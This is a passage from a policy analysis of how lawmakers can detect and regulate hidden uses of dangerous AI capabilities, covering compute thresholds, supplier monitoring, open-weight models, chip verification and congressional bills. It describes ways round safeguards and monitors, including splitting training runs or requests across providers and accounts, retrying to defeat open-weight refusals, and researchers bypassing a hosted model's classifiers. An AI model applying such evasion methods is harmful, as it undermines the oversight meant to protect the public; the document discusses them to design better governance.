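Suppose a dangerous capability takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. Assume a training run lasts 90 days, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by surrounding equipment.

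| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10^25 | 25,700 | 33 megawatts |
| 3 | 1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 megawatts |
| 6 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 25 | 0.03 megawatts |

After three years, a developer can produce the capability without crossing the threshold. After ten years, producing it takes only 25 chips, which would fit in a small room and draw about as much power as 25 homes. If methods improved twice as fast, the threshold would stop covering the capability after 18 months.

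Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then regulate many more developers, including some whose models lack the capability. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 instead. This would keep the number of regulated companies small but would not cover the capability in this example, even at the start.

Developers can also build on existing models. Fine-tuning, which is extra training to adapt a model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training. A company that downloads an open-weight model could add a dangerous skill with far less computing than the threshold, unless the law counts the original training too. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The developer could train the large model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only the small one. Users can also get better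 results from an existing model, without any training, by letting it work longer on each problem.

A developer can also divide a training run between several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Each company would see only small jobs, and the companies would have to compare records to detect the full training run. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether this method can scale to match them.

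The first developer to reach a new capability will probably still need a large cluster, so watching computing power may give regulators an early warning. It can't keep the capability rare for long. Some sceptics think regulating computing power is hopeless. Ansari quotes one, Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governments would have to control all such computing to govern it. His objection is convincing for the 25 chips at the bottom of the table but much less so for the 25,700 at the top.

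### What the supplier of a hosted model can find

Suppliers of hosted models look for misuse mainly with logs and classifiers, and investigators examine the flagged accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company also gets leads from intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic cannot observe how some customers use its models. For example, it could not read the Department of Defense's prompts.

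Suppliers can sometimes uncover sophisticated misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. In another case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, to rewrite the software until they could not. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are weak evidence of how much misuse it misses.

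Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and, in its next update, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

The number of bans rose almost eightfold in the last of these periods, but not necessarily because misuse did. Anthropic may have gained users or improved its detection, or people it had banned may have opened new accounts. The total covers breaches of any of Anthropic's terms, including use from unsupported countries, and the company doesn't break it down by reason.

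None of these figures gives a detection rate, the share of violators who are caught. Assuming every ban was correct, Anthropic caught 95 per cent of violators in the first half of 2026 if 12 million accounts broke the rules, and 10 per cent if 114 million did. Narrower figures do not give a detection rate either. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but it picked the ones it knew most about.

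Another figure suggests that rule-breaking is fairly common among paying customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate presumably leaves out undetected violations, but it also shows that a supplier loses money by enforcing its rules.

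A supplier could estimate the total number of violators by closely examining a random sample of accounts, much as the Danish researchers audited random taxpayers. It could also compare two independent ways of finding violators. Suppose its classifiers find 900 violators and outside tips identify 100, of whom the classifiers had already found 30. If the tips are a fair sample of all violators, the classifiers catch about 30 per cent, so there are about 3,000 violators. But careless violators are easier to find by either method, so the true total is probably higher and the detection rate lower.

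### Split requests and multiple accounts

A user can divide a forbidden project into parts that each look harmless. The identity-card office could ask a hosted model to write its sorting program one routine piece at a time, then assemble the pieces itself. A classifier that checks each request separately would flag none of them. Checking an account's whole history might detect the pattern, but the supplier would have to keep that history for longer.

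Users can also spread their requests over many accounts. If a supplier investigates any account that makes more than 20 suspicious requests a week, a user can make 200 a week without triggering an investigation by making 10 from each of 20 accounts, unless the supplier works out that the accounts belong to the same user.

Suppliers can sometimes trace many accounts to the same user. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each. Anthropic connected them through internet addresses and other technical data. This is another reason not to treat the number of banned accounts as the number of violators, since Anthropic attributed all of these accounts to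 three companies.

The account holder may also be innocent. In one case from Anthropic's threat report, criminals stole the key that a company's software used to connect to an AI model, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from the company.

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) reports that from 8 July Anthropic would ask for photo identification and a selfie from personal account holders it suspected of abuse or of being under age. The checks do not apply to corporate customers or people who connect their own software to Claude, so they would not have stopped the criminals with the stolen key.

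Without such checks, a supplier may know very little about its users. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company suspended the models for everyone and said it had no other way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). But even a supplier that has checked a user's passport doesn't know what the user intends to do.

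### Models on the user's own computers

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no request passes through a supplier. A website may record the download, but not the copies that people pass on afterwards. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a model needs so little computing power that it is extremely difficult to find the computers running it. An outsider has to look for hardware purchases, the model's output or harm from its use. If the user rents chips, the cloud company can see the rental but normally not the requests sent to the model.

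The refusals that a developer trains into an open-weight model also give little protection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of two Chinese models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Open-weight models have so far been less capable than the best hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was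 177 days behind.

The gap changes all the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink again when somebody releases a better open-weight model.

The gap also depends on the skill that researchers measure. In hacking, AISI found in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after both measurements, so the gap may have narrowed. But some tests probably understate the gap. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private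 ones. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

The gap between hosted and open-weight models limits how long suppliers' controls can keep a capability from people who want to misuse it. If a company releases a hosted model with a new hacking ability in January and open-weight models are six months behind, anyone with suitable hardware can have the same ability without supervision in July. After that, as with encrypted messaging, the company's monitoring will mainly catch people who don't bother to switch to an open-weight model.

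AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare, for instance by using the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses. Defenders may have more time than the figures suggest. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company can let defenders use such a model before releasing it publicly.

Suppliers may also be able to lengthen the gap by stopping rivals from copying their models. Anthropic accused three companies, including Moonshot, of such copying. If copying explains much of the progress of open-weight models, detecting it also protects a supplier's other controls. But nobody outside these companies knows how much they gained from copying, and they also have skilled researchers and their own training methods.

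### The price of making use visible

Monitoring exposes lawful users as well as violators. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A log that could reveal the identity-card office's sorting could also let a government identify people who had asked how to organise a protest.

The authorities can already demand some of this information. Anthropic says the US government can use a foreign intelligence law to request the content of users' conversations, and can ask the company to preserve data for 90 days while it seeks a legal order. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national security demands for 2024, a small number for a company with millions of users. But if suppliers keep more data to catch violators, a future government could ask for more.

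Monitoring also leads to mistakes. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 people appealed against a ban from Anthropic, and 42,000 of them, or about 11 per cent, won, up from about 3 per cent in the previous half-year. If 11 per cent of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, 1.2 million accounts lost access unfairly. The true number is probably lower, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Identity checks may also deter legitimate users, such as a journalist who is investigating her government's spyware and does not want her passport attached to her questions.

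On-chip monitoring would give power to whoever controls it. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a remote off-switch, because the few countries that produce the chips could use it against them. A corrupt government could also misuse a register of who owns AI chips. Rules strict enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of ordinary research and business.

Supporters of these controls reply that governments don't need to watch everyone. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and control computing power only where the possible harm justifies acting in advance. Only tens of organisations develop frontier models, so inspectors could focus on them without inspecting people's laptops.

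Some checks also work without reading anyone's data. A cloud company can add up the hours a customer rents chips and alert a regulator when the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the chip's owner can't look into, then sign a statement of which program ran. A developer could use this to prove it had run a required safety test and got a certain result, without showing anyone the model. According to Ansari, the H100 supports this only for work on a single chip, while frontier training needs thousands.

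FlexHEG, a more ambitious design, would put a second processor in a tamper-proof case between the AI chip and the outside world. The second processor would count operations, record digital fingerprints of the training data, and erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case. It could also prove that a developer had not carried out certain kinds of training. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but nobody has built one and tested it against physical attacks.

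These designs work best for questions with a definite technical answer, such as how much computing a developer used or which program it ran. Verifying how people use a model is harder, and Ansari found almost no research on it. A sealed chip could in principle prove that a supplier had run an agreed classifier on every request and passed on only those it flagged. An inspector would then know, without reading everyone's conversations, that the monitoring had taken place.

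Users would still have to trust whoever chose the classifier. A government could demand one that flags criticism of its leaders, and the chip would prove just as reliably that the supplier had run it. The designers of FlexHEG recommend open-source components for the guard, so that outsiders can check the rules it enforces. Publishing a misuse classifier would also let outsiders check it, but it would help violators learn to evade it.

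## Applying the test to particular AI capabilities

Lawmakers who want to restrict an AI capability can work out where to place a rule and what kind to write by asking six questions in order.

1. Can an outsider see the forbidden use, trace it to someone and tell it from lawful use? If so, a ban on the use with ordinary penalties may be enough.
2. If not, can someone see another step, such as training the model, renting computers or ordering materials? If so, the rule should apply to that step.
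3. Does the user need other people's cooperation, for example to win a conviction, get a public contract or keep a good reputation? If so, courts, buyers or colleagues can withhold it.
4. Do many people have good reasons to use the capability? If so, a licence preserves more benefits than a ban, although lawful users will make unlawful ones harder to spot.
5. How soon will anyone be able to download a model with the same capability? Controls on hosted models lose most of their force then, so the government has until that date to put other defences in place.
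6. How much harm could one undetected violation do? The answer determines how much cost and inconvenience a rule can justify.

For five capabilities, the answers point to different rules.

| Capability | Trace | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Requests to a hosted model; sometimes a break-in that the victim notices | Licence for defenders while hosted models are ahead |
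| Designing dangerous organisms | Requests to a hosted model; later, an order for DNA | Licence for researchers and compulsory screening of DNA orders |
| Breaking encryption | Work inside the laboratory that finds the method; nothing the victim can see | Licensed research with a duty to report, and faster replacement of weak encryption |
| Analysing data a government already holds | Logs and staff inside the office | Use ban, limits on combining data, protection for whistleblowers |
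| Automating AI research | Records and computer use inside the laboratory | Licence with resident inspectors |

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

An attacker can download a program and search it for flaws with an AI model without the program's maker knowing. The victim may notice when the attacker uses a flaw to break into a network, but by then the attacker may have shut down a hospital's computers. Defenders search for flaws in the same way so that they can fix them. A ban on searching would stop a lot of this useful work, and officials could hardly enforce it against attackers who run their own models.

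AI companies have begun to license this capability themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers check the requests, and an older, weaker model answers those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards stepped in during under 5 per cent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. By November organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

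OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

False alarms do less damage under Anthropic's system than in peer review, because an innocent user gets a weaker answer instead of an accusation. Anthropic can therefore set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A defender who needs those answers can apply for access to Mythos, and if they misuse it, Anthropic knows which organisation to contact.

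The licence mainly gives defenders time. Open-weight models have been about half a year behind in hacking, and more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Suppose vetted defenders get a model six months before attackers have its equal, and each month they fix 10 per cent of the flaws that remain. They will have fixed about 47 per cent of the flaws by the time attackers start looking, or about 27 per cent if the lead is only three months. Neither lead helps a hospital that never installs the fixes.

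### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government imposed a licence of its own. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get permission before it gave any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials issued the order because they had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

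Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, so anybody could see that it was obeying the order. Few rules on AI are so easy to police. But the shutdown also cut off millions of people whom the government did not want to stop.

It may not have kept much from attackers either. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models and found that several could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, so a licence for Anthropic's models could not keep that skill from anyone who used Moonshot's. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

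On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming work. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he referred to his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German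 broadcaster DW.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated access to a model as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software on a company's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic also could not have known beforehand which kind of safeguard failure would lead officials to act. A government that expects to need such a licence again would do better to write the power into law, with a published standard for when it applies.

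### Designing dangerous organisms

Someone who wants to make a virus more infectious can avoid AI suppliers' monitoring by using an open-weight model. But they still need DNA, cells, equipment and skill to turn a design into a working virus.

Researchers usually order DNA from companies that make sequences to customers' specifications. Many of these companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. An outsider can therefore see the order that follows the use of the AI, wherever the model ran.

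Voluntary screening of DNA orders leaves a gap because the buyer chooses the seller. If 19 companies in 20 screen their orders, a buyer who wants to avoid screening only has to find the twentieth, so a law that covers every seller is worth much more than a scheme that covers nearly all of them. The buyer might still split an order between several companies or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA, so the law would have to cover the machines too. AI can also help to disguise an order. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The makers improved the software, but it still missed some.

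Many biologists have good reasons to ask about dangerous organisms, such as developing vaccines, so a licence for vetted laboratories makes more sense than a complete ban. It should probably be stricter than the licence for hacking tools, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone. Suppliers and governments also have more reason to delay the release of open copies of a model with this capability, since one successful user could start an epidemic. Once such copies exist, screening DNA orders will still work, but the licence will restrain only people who choose a hosted model.

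### Breaking encryption

A thief who can break a bank's encryption can copy its customers' messages from the network and read them at home. The bank sees only its usual traffic. If he is careful about how he uses what he learns, nobody may ever suspect that he read the messages.

Outsiders could not tell how far AI companies had got with this capability either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might overturn the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely. But on 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) still gave a reason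 to doubt rumours that companies were hiding dangerous results.

A week later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

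VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that officials had known for months about unexpectedly fast progress towards breaking encryption, because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told them. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

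The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing discovery, because nobody can assume that a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She does support careful disclosure of discoveries and closer work with security agencies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies, which cited her, also have a commercial interest in continuing.

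Her argument is still hard to answer. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third probably can too. The fear of theft is a good reason to limit who sees the results, but a weaker reason to stop looking for weaknesses. A pause might help if it delayed a full attack until more of the internet had changed its encryption. But only companies that agreed to it would pause, and outsiders couldn't check whether they had.

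A ban on the research would also deprive the government of its best source of information. It knew about the weaknesses because the companies reported them, and a company that expected punishment for finding one would have a reason not to report it. A licence to search for weaknesses, with a duty to report them, avoids this problem. Inspectors could check some reports easily. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a full attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. When an attack only speeds up part of the work, experts may have to check the mathematics.

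Replacing weak encryption removes most of the gain from breaking it. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that AI had become good at codebreaking at the best possible time, because the world was already moving to new encryption methods and could still test them. He added that this would not hold if AI undermines the new methods too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The change will not protect messages that a spy has already copied, since he can store them until he can read them.

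### Data a government already holds

The identity-card office's sorting is the hardest of the five to control from outside, because the office can do it without buying anything or involving a supplier or a court.

Merging data is a more visible step. Faces are a weak guide to how people vote. Donation records, petition signatures or the movements of people's phones would be far better, but the office would have to get them from another agency or a commercial broker. A 1988 American law requires federal agencies to sign a written agreement and publish a notice before they compare certain sets of records by computer, with exceptions for some police and intelligence work. A rule like this works as a licence for each merger, and it applies when the office asks for the donation records, whatever software it plans to use on them.

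Sorting citizens by how they vote should still be banned completely, with the ban backed by logs that staff can't edit and protection for whistleblowers. The office has no legitimate need to know how citizens vote, so the ban wouldn't prevent any useful work.

### AI research inside a laboratory

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. Some people want to stop fully automated AI research, in which models would design and test their successors without people directing the work. From outside a data centre, this would look the same as permitted research, because the centre uses the same amount of electricity whether a person or a model chose the experiment.

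A company that hands its research to AI models also needs fewer people to carry it out, so fewer people see the work, and a leak becomes less likely as people lose control of it.

A ban alone would therefore reward the least scrupulous company, much like the unenforced insider-trading laws. But very few companies do frontier research, so a government could afford to put inspectors inside each one, as the American nuclear regulator does at every commercial power plant. The inspectors could require a named employee to approve each large experiment and then look for experiments without an approval, as with the numbered orders suggested for the identity-card office. They would also have to check that employees review experiments carefully before approving them, since someone who approves 480 in an eight-hour day has an average of one minute for each.

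### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What a violation would look like | Who would see it |
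|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A developer avoids an audit or hides a hazard | An outside auditor |
| MONITOR Act | A developer releases a model without approval | Anyone, once the model is on sale |
| SAFE AI Act | A developer uses an untested model, even in-house, or exceeds a limit on its research | Government evaluators inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the bill, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so competing verifiers will do better than fixed rules. But the verifiers will need access and a reason to be strict. If developers can choose their verifier, one that finds too many hazards may lose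 customers.

An earlier draft set a penalty of $1 million for each violation, including failure to report a hazard an auditor had found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If reporting the hazard would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $50 million, the developer would gain by staying silent even if it were certain to be fined. The power to suspend a model's development or deployment, which the Foundation for American Innovation describes in the July version, is a much larger threat.

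Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A company can't sell a model to the public in secret, so violations would be easy to see. But a rule that applies only to release would miss automated research, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling either. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Secrecy may protect technical details, but it prevents developers from learning what standard they must meet and prevents Congress from checking whether officials apply it fairly.

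The SAFE AI Act comes closest to monitoring hidden uses where they take place, by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them internally or externally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated research. The sponsors also propose civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think this is the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about six months in hacking, so a hacking capability that appeared on the day the bill passed could be on people's own computers a year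 before most of the rules applied.

All three depend on having enough competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar plan, in which pre-release testing would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

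### Calls to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call for a ban that goes further than any of these bills. The ban would prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute used "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly outperforms all people at almost every mental task.

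A law that only repeated this definition would be enforced too late. Inspectors can test whether a model outperforms everyone only after a developer has trained it, and before training the developer could honestly say that it did not expect that result. A ban on AI that "could cause human extinction" would be worse, because prosecutors might have no proof until the disaster began. A penalty would also do little to deter developers if the violation could destroy the authorities who would impose it.

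Nuclear inspectors avoid this difficulty by looking for the ingredients of a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors can raise the alarm when that much is missing, without waiting for someone to build it. An AI law would need a similar measure, such as computing power, the results of capability tests or how much research is automated.

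Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. At the 400 trillion useful operations a second assumed earlier, eight chips would take about 99 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Owning a ninth chip without monitoring would break the rule, and chip makers, sellers and inspectors could all see it. But thousands of universities and companies have good reasons to own more than eight, so in practice this would be a licensing system for most of the industry. The limit would also become less effective over time. In the earlier example, where better methods halve the chips needed every year, eight would be enough after 12 years.

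Developers can also design around a substitute measure. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles, defining some of them by features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts. Manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without those features. An AI developer facing a limit on training could focus instead on having its model use more computation for each answer.

Supporters of a ban can reply that a public statement doesn't need the precision of a statute. A short demand can win support for the aim, and lawyers can work out the thresholds afterwards. Supporters can also argue for erring on the low side with the first threshold, because a government can relax a limit that proves too strict but can't undo the training of a system that escapes control. This argument is good if the danger is as great as they believe, but they still have to choose a threshold before officials can enforce anything.

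### Whether severe harm justifies a ban that catches few

A critic might object that these six questions make a ban on use look least attractive when nobody can see the use, so a lawmaker who followed them might leave the most dangerous hidden uses lawful.

Whether to act at all, though, depends on how much harm the rule would prevent. Visibility only helps the lawmaker choose the stage and type of rule. Suppose five people a year try to use AI to start an epidemic, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and an epidemic would do €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €5 billion a year. A ban on use that deters only 2 per cent of attempts saves €100 million a year, so it is well worth having if it costs €30 million a year to run. Now suppose 10,000 people a year break a rule against using AI in peer review, and each does €1,000 of harm. Deterring 2 per cent of them saves €200,000 a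 year, so a ban that costs €30 million a year to run is not worth having.

| Rule against the epidemic | Share of attempts it stops | Harm it prevents | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use alone | 2% | €100 million | €30 million | €70 million |
| Screening of DNA orders alone | 60% | €3,000 million | €500 million | €2,500 million |
| Both | 60.8% | €3,040 million | €530 million | €2,510 million |

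The harm is severe enough to justify even the weak ban, but the lawmaker gains about 36 times as much by screening DNA orders, where someone can see the violation. Once screening is in place, the ban adds only €10 million, because fewer attempts remain for it to deter. It may still be worth passing, since prosecutors could act if an attempt came to light by chance or through an informer, and laboratory staff would know what to report.

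These results depend heavily on guesses. If the chance of success were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would fall to €50 million a year, and neither rule would pay for itself. Nobody has good data on these chances, so a lawmaker should check whether a rule looks worthwhile across the range of plausible estimates.

A large possible harm also makes a badly designed ban more harmful. Suppose a ban on AI tools that find software flaws deters 2 per cent of attackers. Defenders obey it too, so they fix fewer flaws, and each remaining attack does 5 per cent more damage. Total harm rises by 2.9 per cent, or €145 million a year if attacks would otherwise do €5 billion of damage a year.
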